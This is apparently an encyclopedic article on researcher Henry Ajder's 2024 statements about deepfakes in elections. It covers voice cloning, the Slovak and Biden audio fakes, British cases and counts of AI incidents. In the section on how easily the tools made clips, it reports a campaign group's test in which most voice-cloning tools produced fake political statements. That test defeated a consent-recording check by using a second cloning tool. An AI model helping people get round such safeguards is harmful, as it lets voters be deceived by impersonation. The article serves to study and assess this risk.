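# Henry Ajder on deepfakes in the 2024 elections

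## Who Henry Ajder is and what he commented on in 2024

Henry Ajder is a British researcher and adviser on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. He specialises in deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. In 2024, when about two billion people were due to vote, news organisations in Britain, the United States, Turkey and Australia asked him whether deepfakes could mislead voters or decide a result. His answers mostly reached the public as a few sentences in other people's articles, so it matters when he gave them and to whom.

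### Career and clients

Ajder studied philosophy before he worked on deepfakes. He took an undergraduate degree at Warwick and a master's at Cambridge, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder*, and finished the master's in 2017, the year the first deepfakes appeared. Champions Speakers Agency, which takes bookings for him, says he was at the British innovation foundation Nesta in 2018. He then joined Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built software to detect AI-generated media and later became Sensity.

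His reputation rests largely on one report from that job, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, September 2019), which was an attempt to count the deepfake videos on the open web. The count was 14,678, up from 7,964 the previous December, and 96 percent of the videos were pornographic. On the dedicated pornography sites, every person targeted was a woman.

The famous 96 percent figure has limits. The team collected every video on the largest pornographic deepfake sites, but on YouTube they looked mainly at channels that specialised in deepfakes, so they could easily have missed a political fake from an ordinary account. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder admitted that they had also largely skipped the dark web and had hardly looked beyond the English-speaking internet. They counted only video,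 so the total left out audio, which worried Ajder most by 2024.

A few pages of the 2019 study covered politics. Deeptrace had advised on political crises in Gabon and Malaysia, and experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. In Gabon, the government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months. He looked strange in it, people on social media declared it a deepfake, and soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited his odd appearance. The damage came from the suspicion that the video was fake, a danger Ajder returned to in 2024. He told Fortune (2019) in October that most deepfakes were not yet good enough to fool most people, though he expected them to improve.

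Ajder founded his consultancy, Latent Space Advisory, in September 2020, according to *Henry Ajder*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff. The consultancy does speaking, consulting and broadcasting work. He also led an MIT research programme on the politics of synthetic media, called "Just Joking?", and was head of policy at Metaphysic, the company behind the viral Tom Cruise deepfakes. Jesus College, Cambridge, where he is a research associate, lists both posts in its profile of him, *Henry Ajder*. In 2022 he presented the BBC Radio 4 documentary series *The Future Will Be Synthesised*. The omnibus edition covers sexual image abuse and includes his interview with a woman who had been targeted with deepfakes. He is not hostile to the technology, though. He told the college that the idea he most wanted people to take from his work was that the authentic and the synthetic are not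 direct opposites.

His clients have included the European Commission, the UK Home Office and the consulting firm EY, as well as technology companies with a financial stake in how governments regulate deepfakes. JLA's *Henry Ajder*, another speakers' agency page, lists him as an adviser to the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and a member of the advisory council of Meta's Reality Labs. Adobe sells editing software with generative tools, and its initiative promotes content credentials, signed information attached to a media file that records its origin and edits. A law requiring such records would suit Adobe. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, where deepfakes circulate, and would have to carry out many of the rules that legislators were proposing. The Org also lists roles at Synthesia, which sells AI video avatars, and GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection, but gives no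 dates for these roles, so they may be later than 2024.

Nobody has shown that a client shaped what Ajder said, and some of it cannot have pleased Meta. In January 2024 he told the Financial Times that he doubted the platforms' policies on AI content would make much difference, since the platforms could not reliably detect that content at scale (reposted in full as Today in the Markets' *The rising threat to democracy of AI-powered disinformation*). His advice that autumn was closer to his clients' interests. *What the US election tells us about deepfake politics* (Dudley-Nicholson and Rae, 2024), written for the Australian Associated Press, reported that he favoured mandatory disclosure over a ban on AI in election material. That may well be the right policy, but it is also the one a company in Adobe's position would choose.

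### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and voice clones

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user name. On 2 November 2017, the user "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for people who used deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to put the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the idea had already spread, and other programmers improved the face-swapping code on GitHub, a public software repository.

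Ajder told TechInformed (2024) that "deepfake" for a while meant only one harmful use of one face-swapping tool. Then people stretched the word to cover lip-synchronised video, AI-generated images and cloned voices, and some even called ChatGPT a deepfake for text. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* includes all of these except text, on the ground that the term has always been about realistic depictions of people. Ajder thinks no neat, universally agreed definition exists, and that whether deepfakes are bad depends on what counts as one. He had noticed that headlines about "deepfakes" differ vastly in tone from headlines about "generative AI", although they often describe the same underlying technology.

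How deepfakes are defined affects the argument about elections. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Deepfakes and their threat to global democracy* (2024) defines a deepfake as audio or visual content that uses generative AI to mimic a person's likeness or voice. That includes the memes of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, dancing, which Ajder gave as an example of campaign material that was not meant to fool anyone. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, in a story available as The Express Tribune's *US elections* (2024), described deepfakes as content convincing enough to fool at least some voters. That wording excludes the Modi memes and any clumsy fake that nobody believed. It also partly settles in advance whether deepfakes fool voters, a question the broader definition leaves open because it does not require deceit.

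Even broadly defined, political deepfakes were a small share of all deepfakes. The Munich Security Conference, writing about the 2024 elections, cited an estimate that sexually explicit fakes of women still made up about 90 percent of the total.

A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI. In 2019, Ajder and his co-authors used a near-synonym, "shallowfake", which they credited to Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS. They borrowed three categories from the Washington Post: real footage presented in a false context, footage with passages cut out or spliced in, and doctored footage. Their main example was a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone had slowed her speech until she seemed to slur. The video drew more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page alone, and commenters called her drunk. The edit needed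 only basic software. Relabelling footage is even easier. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes videos that are presented as coming from one place but were shot in another.

Human mimicry also counts as a cheapfake, but it can be hard to distinguish from a deepfake. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary because he believed his German boss had phoned and told him to. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, blamed synthetic audio. But as Ajder and colleagues pointed out, nobody released a recording, and without one an outsider cannot tell whether the voice came from a machine or a good impressionist.

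The insurer alleged a voice clone, a synthetic copy of a real person's voice that an AI model makes from recordings of that person. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), developers train the voice on samples and then give it a script. A typical system starts from a general speech model, which has learned to turn text into speech from many hours of recordings of many speakers. The user supplies a recording of the target, and the software reduces it to a set of numbers representing the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The speech model then turns the user's typed text into speech that fits those numbers, and a final component converts the result into an audio file. Alternatively, the user records the lines himself, and the software swaps in the target's voice while keeping the user's timing and emphasis.

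Training the general model accounts for most of the expense, and a company has to do it only once. Each new voice then needs just a short sample. In a September 2023 interview, the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder on generative AI* (2023), Ajder said that cloning a voice took a few minutes of recordings, and any politician has far more than that online. Audio also takes less training data and computing power than video, according to *Audio deepfakes*, a guide by the German broadcaster DW.

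Deepfakes became cheaper and easier to make. In 2019, a seller in Ajder's survey charged $10 for every 50 words of cloned speech, and many of the programs people could run themselves required coding skills and a powerful graphics processor. In March 2024, the Associated Press's *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide* (Swenson and Chan, 2024) reported that free and low-cost services let anyone with a smartphone make convincing fakes. Ajder described a "perfect trifecta of realism, efficiency and accessibility" to the Financial Times.

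### The election calendar

That drop in price coincided with what journalists and officials called a global election year, or a "super election year", because so many large countries voted in 2024. The totals vary with what people count. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote of more than 2 billion voters in 50 countries. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* gives a larger figure, more than 41 percent of the world's population, because it includes everyone who lives in those countries, even children.

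Three of these elections come up most often in connection with Ajder. India voted in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June (Kohlman, 2024, *Indian Voters Inundated with Deepfakes During the Largest Democratic Exercise*), with nearly a billion people eligible. The United Kingdom held its general election on 4 July, six weeks after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called it. The United States voted on 5 November.

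The case reporters kept bringing up came from Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, which is easy to confuse with the country's presidential election in spring 2024. Two days before the 2023 vote, an audio clip spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. The best-known British clips also date from autumn 2023. A fake recording of the Labour leader Keir Starmer abusing his staff appeared in October, and one of the London mayor Sadiq Khan talking about the Remembrance weekend marches appeared in November. So when Ajder talked about election deepfakes in the first half of 2024, much of his evidence was from the year before.

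### His statements in 2024

Ajder's main public statements on the subject that year are the following. EY's podcast differs from the others. It is a long interview, but with a client, and EY's summary covers voice cloning and the need for new laws without mentioning elections.

| Date in 2024 | Outlet | How the outlet introduced him |
|---|---|---|
| January | Financial Times, reposted by Today in the Markets | Expert on AI and deepfakes, adviser to Adobe, Meta and EY |
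| March | Podcast by EY | Renowned figure in AI and synthetic media |
| 14 March | Associated Press, by Swenson and Chan | Expert in generative AI who runs Latent Space Advisory |
| Early June | TechInformed | Author of the 2019 study, adviser to EY, Adobe, Meta and the European Commission |
| 25 June | Anadolu, carried by The Express Tribune | Deepfake expert |
| 29 October to 5 November | Australian Associated Press, by Dudley-Nicholson and Rae | AI expert and Adobe adviser |

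Two of the dates are inferred. TechInformed spoke to Ajder on the eve of Infosecurity Europe, a trade conference that opened in London on 4 June. The Australian story is undated, but its reporters were at GitHub Universe, a software conference held in San Francisco on 29 and 30 October, and the American election had not yet taken place when they wrote. The story therefore probably dates from the week before the vote.

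The Financial Times, TechInformed and the Australian agency each mentioned at least one of his technology clients. The Associated Press named only his own firm, and Anadolu gave no affiliation, so readers could not have learned from either agency's reports that he advised Adobe or Meta.

Of Ajder's six statements, the TechInformed interview covers elections most fully. He gave it just after India had finished voting and a month before Britain voted. By the time he spoke to the Australians, both results were in, but the United States had not yet voted. All six statements therefore predate the year's most closely watched election, and his comments about votes were either forecasts or interim judgements.

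## Why he considered fake audio the most dangerous kind

Ajder was unsure whether deepfakes changed votes, but when TechInformed asked him about the fake clip of Sadiq Khan in June 2024, he called voice audio "by far the most potent deepfake type". He argued that a voice recording gives the listener little to check, and that people are better at judging what they see than what they hear. The worst clips also pose as secret or leaked recordings, which journalists struggle to verify.

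### The argument and its premises

Ajder called audio a "less rich" medium than video, with smaller files and so fewer clues that a recording is fake. File size is a loose measure of this. Nicolas Müller, a machine-learning researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC who has studied how well people detect fake recordings, explained it better. He told DW that a video contains sound, pictures and the synchrony between them. A forger can make a mistake in any of these, for instance by making the lips close too late for a "b". A voice clip has only the voice and any background noise.

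The claim about eyes and ears got stronger between interviews. In March 2024 Ajder said it was understandable that Slovak voters might fall for fake clips, because people are "much more used to judging with our eyes than with our ears", as Swenson and Chan reported. That is a remark about habit. By June he was saying that people are "much better" at assessing visual material, which is a claim about ability, and one that researchers can test. He cited no experiment in either interview. Later that month he told Anadolu that even he found it increasingly difficult to call a voice clip definitely real or definitely fake, and that it was harder still for the average person. (In the version The Express Tribune carried, he also says that the average internet user can tell deepfakes from authentic content. Since his next remarks imply the opposite, the sentence has probably lost a "not".)

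Fake audio may also be more dangerous because it is less familiar. Most people have heard of Photoshop and know that a photograph can be doctored, but fewer know that software can copy a voice. An interviewee in Dubawa's *The growing threat of audio deepfakes*, which draws on fact-checking during Ghana's election, thought the public was mostly unaware that this was possible and wanted to start by telling them.

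Fake audio can also be passed off as a "leaked" recording of a private conversation. Reporters can check a suspicious clip of a public speech against other recordings, since the speech has a date, an audience and usually several cameras, but they have nothing to compare with a supposedly secret conversation. Bad sound would make a broadcast suspect, but people expect it from a hidden phone. Ajder told the Financial Times in January 2024 that when a viral story is shaky and platforms respond slowly, bad-faith actors and biased media fill the vacuum "with confirmation" (Today in the Markets has the text).

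This last premise has good support. Mike Russell, an audio professional with more than 25 years' experience, analysed the clip of Starmer abusing his staff at length. He found no AI glitches, and some of his tests suggested that the clip was real, but he could also make extremely realistic fakes of Starmer's voice. Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* quotes him as saying it was "impossible to confirm 100%" either way. A newsroom on deadline is unlikely to settle a question that a specialist could not.

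### What listening experiments found

In the best-known test of ordinary listeners, *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people and asked them to pick out the fakes. Listeners caught only 73 percent of the fakes, even though they knew that some of the clips were false. Voters scrolling through their phones get no such warning. Letting some listeners hear examples of fakes first helped only slightly, so telling the public about voice cloning may do less good than the Ghanaian fact-checkers hoped.

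Listeners did worse in later studies. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid asked participants whether a clone and a real recording came from the same speaker, and separately whether a given voice was AI-generated. Participants took the clone for the real person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised AI voices as AI only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nadine Lavan and colleagues reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) that listeners judged 58 percent of clones to be human, and only 62 percent of real recordings.

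People are bad at spotting fake voices, but the evidence doesn't support Ajder's claim that they are worse at it than at spotting fake pictures. If anything, it points the other way. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found average accuracy of about 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for still images. The margins of error are wide and the fakes varied in quality, so these figures don't establish that people are better at detecting fake audio. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) cites Diel and colleagues when it lists text, audio and images together as things most people can no longer tell from the real thing.

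Müller's point about cues can still hold. An analyst who examines a video frame by frame may well find more cues than one who has only a sound file, even if a casual viewer doesn't use them. That would make audio a bigger problem for fact-checkers than for voters, which is a narrower claim than Ajder's.

### How easily the tools made clips

Ajder also thought the tools had become realistic and accessible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this in May 2024 for its report *Attack of the Voice Clones*. It picked the six most popular public voice-cloning tools by web traffic and gave them samples of about two minutes from eight politicians, including Biden, Trump, Sunak, Starmer and Macron. It then asked each tool for five false statements in each voice, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats or a confession to misusing campaign funds, for a total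 of 240 tests.

| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 | 25 | 22 |

The researchers succeeded in 193 of 240 tests, or 80 percent. Only ElevenLabs refused any requests. It blocked the voices of all five American and British politicians but allowed those of the three from the EU. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required users to upload a recording of a set statement, to prevent cloning from old speeches, but the researchers used a different cloning tool to produce the statement. Invideo AI also added its own material, expanding a short line about bomb threats for Biden's voice into a minute-long speech.

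These tests measured safeguards and are much weaker evidence of how listeners would respond. A clip counted as convincing if at least two researchers agreed that it could mislead people, and the researchers knew that every clip was fake. The group was also campaigning for regulation. The tests do show that a member of the public could easily get a usable clone of a head of government's voice. That doesn't establish that audio was special, because the same group had already reported that popular image generators readily produced fake pictures of candidates.

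### The Slovak recording

The Slovak clip comes closest to the case Ajder described. It is two minutes and thirteen seconds of a conversation that never took place. In it, Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seem to plan to buy Romani votes, manipulate the count and bribe journalists, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023).

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructed how the hoax spread. Someone created the video file after 10 a.m. on 28 September, two days before the vote. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha", whose posts he had forwarded 27 times before. More than 13,000 people saw it there. At about three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament,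 posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew some 50,000 views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total at more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 on Instagram. Tomas Krissak of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, said in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that hundreds of thousands had heard it. Nobody could count the people who got it by chain email or in private Telegram groups.

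Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before an election, and as The Dial explains, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip. The police warned of fake videos and recordings in general without mentioning this one. Šimečka still called the clip a "colossal, blatant stupidity", and the editor of Denník N denounced it as a deepfake. AFP began checking at 3:45 p.m. and published its finding shortly before ten, nearly ten hours after Harabin's post. In the meantime Marček, a politician, had filled the vacuum Ajder talked about by telling his followers that he had no doubt the recording was real.

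The Record, citing Wired, noted that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked audio. Meta still began blocking posts by late evening.

The recording was not very good, which complicates the argument that cloned voices are powerful. Tódová's voice breaks off mid-sentence, the intonation slips, and there are odd pauses before she replies. She thought it too silly for anyone to believe, until friends wrote that their college-educated colleagues did. The clip circulated as a video with a still picture of the two speakers and, according to the International Press Institute's *Slovakia*, subtitles. Many people were therefore reading the conversation as much as listening to it, and they got it from politicians they may already have trusted. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that research on misinformation has neglected politicians' role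 as amplifiers.

A Slovak interior ministry unit judged the recording artificial because of its unnatural tempo, but the data analyst Josef Šlerka told Kőváry Sólymos that it was impossible to say exactly how it was made. Tódová filed a criminal complaint and testified on 6 March 2024, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*, which described the clip's creator as unknown.

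### The Biden robocall

In New Hampshire, by contrast, the man responsible confessed. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, voters got a robocall (an automated call that plays a recorded message) in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. NHPR's *NH authorities investigating robocall that uses artificially created Biden voice* reported that the message opened with "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told people to save their votes for November. According to Popular Science, the voice said that voting on Tuesday "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump again".

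The caller ID was also fake and pointed to Kathy Sullivan, treasurer of a political fund that was urging Democrats to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. Sullivan learned of the calls when a relative texted her about one that seemed to come from her or her husband, according to CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024).

Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, had ordered the message. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reported that he paid Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording, and that he estimated he spent about $500 in total. Kramer had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals in the primary, but said he acted alone and wanted to warn the country about the dangers of AI. Carpenter said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden.

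Ramer described the scale only as thousands of voters, while the state's attorney general estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million, and New Hampshire prosecutors indicted him, according to Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

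Ajder cited this robocall when he told the Australian Associated Press that fake audio was coming close to a "smoking gun", a deepfake proven to have changed voters' minds (Dudley-Nicholson and Rae). The call supports some parts of his argument better than others. It cost very little, and the lack of a picture raised no suspicion because nobody expects one with a phone call. But it was easy to check, because it was not presented as a leak, the man it imitated could deny making it, and officials could correct its central claim, which was about voting rules, without analysing any audio. The next day, the attorney general's office told voters to disregard the message.

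### The Streeting clips

In the same interview Ajder said that fake audio in Britain had made "certain candidates in hotly contested seats" appear to say they did not care about Palestinians and Gaza. He did not name the candidates, but the closest match is a clip of Wes Streeting, Labour's shadow health secretary, which was circulating on X on 3 July 2024, the day before the general election. A man asks whether he gives a damn about innocent Palestinians being killed, and a voice like Streeting's swears at him and says no. One post had over 823,000 views when Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* (2024) appeared. Streeting held his seat by only 528 votes against an independent who had campaigned on Gaza.

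The clip may not have been a deepfake. Full Fact could not determine whether it came from AI, some other kind of editing or an impersonator. Streeting said it was so poor that "shallow fake" was a better name. In *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'*, Rosalynd Southern, who studies political communication at the University of Liverpool, calls it a poor human impression. She describes no forensic test, so this is an informed listener's opinion, and the experiments above are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

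Streeting had also been targeted a few weeks earlier. An X account called Men for Wes posted footage of him on a BBC programme in which he seemed to mutter "silly woman" about his colleague Diane Abbott. The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* treated the clip as one of a series of deepfakes. Southern thinks the account holder imitated Streeting and spliced the result into the real footage. One user backed up the clip by posing as a floor manager on the programme, and another did so by falsely suggesting that the BBC had pulled the episode. Some viewers were fooled, including a 64-year-old who told the BBC that he had at first believed the clip could be real.

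If Southern is right, the Gaza clip was a cheapfake, which weakens the idea that AI audio was the new danger in that election. Ajder's phrase "fake audio" is accurate either way, although the article quoted it in a story about deepfakes. His point about verification also applies to a mimic. Full Fact could not verify the clip because it had no identifiable background noise and no names except "Wes", and those clues would be missing whether a person or a machine had produced the voice. But the danger would then come from recordings that can't be verified, which impressionists have been able to make since the tape recorder was invented.

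With AI, a forger no longer needs a talent for imitating voices, and the result may be more convincing. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), a study with 2,215 participants, Matthew Groh and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting deepfakes of political speeches when the voice came from the latest speech software than when a voice actor supplied it. Yet the British pranksters seem to have managed without AI voices. Another of their clips showed the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst insulting the voters of his prospective constituency, and Southern concluded that AI had altered Akehurst's mouth movements while a person did the voice.

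## Whether deepfakes changed votes

A fake recording can fool people who were never going to vote for its target. Arguments about deepfakes in elections often run five claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

- **People used deepfakes.** One verified example is enough.
- **Deepfakes deceived people.** This takes evidence of what viewers or listeners believed, such as interviews or a survey.
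- **They changed opinions.** Researchers have to compare people who met the fake with similar people who did not.
- **They changed votes.** Somebody must have voted differently, or stayed at home, because of the fake.
- **They changed a result.** The votes gained or lost must be enough to overturn the winning margin.

Proof that a deepfake lowered voters' opinion of a candidate doesn't establish that it changed their votes, because people can think worse of a candidate and still vote for them. Some deepfakes could also reduce a candidate's votes without changing anyone's opinion. The Biden robocall could have done this by giving his supporters a false reason to stay at home.

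### Ajder's verdict from March to November

In March 2024 Ajder was already sure that deepfakes deceived some people. He told Swenson and Chan that it was easy to find people who were "clearly confused" about what was real. They also reported that he thought deepfakes could affect elections, and that the remaining question was how much.

In June TechInformed asked Ajder whether Britain was about to have its first "deepfake election". He said the description was fair, since the tools had matured and people were making a huge amount of content. But he said evidence that deepfakes would swing the vote was "lacking", and that no study had concluded that one had cost an MP their seat. Costing an MP a seat is a much harder test than swinging some votes, and he moved from one to the other in the same answer. Later that month he told Anadolu it was "still not entirely clear" whether the fakes could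 change opinions and votes, though he saw a strong chance they would influence people, The Express Tribune reported.

Shortly before the American vote, Ajder told Dudley-Nicholson and Rae that he still saw no "smoking gun", though he thought fake audio was getting close and could become a more serious risk.

Ajder's view hardly changed. The March version, which is the reporters' paraphrase, sounds stronger, as if some effect on elections were already certain. In the Australian interview, he used almost the same sentence but said only that deepfakes would be "used in a political context". His tone about audio did change, but his main example was the New Hampshire robocall, which was already more than four months old when he said the evidence was lacking.

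### Who heard the Khan clip

The Sadiq Khan clip, in which the mayor seemed to back pro-Palestinian marches on Remembrance weekend, helps explain Ajder's caution. He told TechInformed that the clip was about an inflammatory topic and came at a tense moment, and that Khan was right to be concerned. However, he didn't think it would have affected the mayoral election, because the people it was aimed at "already thought these things about Khan". It validated and emboldened them, but few of them would have voted for Khan anyway.

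There is some support for this. *Deepfake technology is manipulating UK politics* (2024), by the anti-far-right group HOPE not hate, says that far-right groups promoted the audio. It also describes hundreds of football hooligans and far-right activists gathering in central London on Armistice Day, supposedly to protect the Cenotaph, the national war memorial. Khan worried more about violence than votes, according to TechInformed's *London mayor Sadiq Khan says deepfake almost caused serious disorder* (2024). Full Fact reported that the Metropolitan Police decided the clip was not a criminal offence.

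But we can't infer who else heard a clip from the politics of the people who promoted it. The BBC traced this one to TikTok, where all sorts of users see videos from strangers. Khan won a third term in May 2024 by about 11 percentage points. That fits Ajder's reading, but Khan would also have won if the clip had cost him several thousand votes.

The argument is also incomplete, because a fake that reaches only a candidate's opponents can still affect the result if it makes more of them vote. Ajder said the clip emboldened its audience, but nobody measured whether this made them more likely to vote.

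### Open campaigning in India and South Korea

Ajder gave TechInformed two examples of open campaigning, the memes of Narendra Modi dancing and an avatar that presented South Korea's president to younger voters. He didn't date the avatar, but it was probably "AI Yoon", which Yoon Suk-yeol's team used in his 2022 presidential campaign, so it is weak evidence about 2024. The Modi memes are a better example. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) reports that one showed him dancing to a song by the rapper Lil Yachty, and that Modi responded with a joke about his own dancing.

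India's parties used AI for much more than memes. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) puts their spending on AI-generated material at an estimated $50 million, out of $16 billion in total election spending. That is about 0.3 percent of the total, or eight cents for each of the 642 million people who voted. The tools were cheap, so that money could buy a lot of material. Shakti Singh Rathore, a member of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in Rajasthan, spent $24,000 on personalised videos and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents a person.

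BJP volunteers in the same state got WhatsApp videos of a party leader greeting each of them by name, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements. In Tamil Nadu, the AIADMK party posted a minute-long video of its late leader J. Jayalalithaa. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) launched an AI presenter that wished voters a happy Holi, and workers for the Aam Aadmi Party released voice clones of Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, while he was in jail.

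The word "open" fits some of these fakes better than others. Few viewers can have thought that Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, had recorded a new speech, and the Kejriwal clips carried an AI disclaimer. Rathore's messages had no disclaimer, as Dhanuraj and colleagues noted, and a voter who hears a politician say his name may well believe that the politician recorded the message for him. Other Indian fakes were plainly deceptive, such as the videos of the Bollywood stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticising Modi.

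Campaign material can also change votes without deceiving anyone. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, appeared as a likeable AI-generated cartoon and won the presidency. A search for deceptive fakes that swung an election would miss any votes the cartoon won him, though a cartoon made without AI might have won just as many.

### What the counts found

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was one of several groups that tried to count AI incidents in the 2024 elections, and it published a series of reports. In May 2024 its researchers found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That summer they identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined,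 as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported. They found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Sam Stockwell, who led the work, wrote in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, given to Parliament in January 2025, that his team had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected results across 2024. He gave two reasons. There was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. The second reason is also Ajder's point about the Khan clip.

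For the British election, Stockwell's team monitored what journalists and others had published. That method can show how many fakes people noticed, but not how anyone voted after seeing one. So the IET article overstates the evidence when it says that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Ajder's word, "lacking", is closer to what the researchers could know.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material, for example by translating a speech. This supports Ajder's remark about open campaigning. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that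 each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes about the American election outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one.

The two had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they were assessing their own forecast. They acknowledged that the database might be missing many entries. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. People also sometimes believe satire, so a deepfake can mislead them even if its maker didn't intend it to.

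The largest count is in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. The paper covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident. Parties and candidates produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known source.

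IPIE reported that 69 percent of the incidents had a harmful role in the election. This doesn't contradict the Turing Institute, because the panel built its database from media reports and the percentage records how incidents were portrayed. Journalists are also more likely to write about a scandalous fake than a translated speech. In its press release, IPIE (2025) said the specific impact of generative AI on particular elections remained difficult to measure. CIVICUS wrongly calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation, though the panel also counted constructive uses. But it usefully points out that low counts in some countries may partly reflect thin press coverage. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, while Mozambique and Palau were among the countries with the fewest.

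Two figures from India avoid some of these problems because they measure AI fakes against other content in circulation. Gupta and Mathews report that only 2 percent of the stories reviewed by Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort backed by Google, involved deepfakes or other AI-generated content. A study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh found AI content in 1 percent of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The WhatsApp study probably comes closest to what ordinary voters saw.

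These counts show that people used deepfakes, and they suggest that the volume was modest, which makes a large overall effect unlikely. A single fake could still sway a close race in its last days, as people feared had happened in Slovakia.

### The dispute over Slovakia

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who appeared in the same June 2024 Anadolu story as Ajder, said that in some notable cases there was "attribution of significant effect", citing the fake Šimečka recording, The Express Tribune reported. He was describing an effect that people attributed to the clip, and he offered no measurement of it. He also said that AI had so far complemented traditional campaigning and influence operations without greatly multiplying their effect, a view close to Ajder's.

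The case that the clip changed votes rests on its late release and on Šimečka's loss to Robert Fico after leading in the exit polls. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, by Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, argues that the exit polls probably understated Fico's support because his supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them. A simpler objection is that exit polls question people who have already voted. Any votes the clip changed would have shown up in the exit polls as well as in the result, so the clip can't explain the difference between them.

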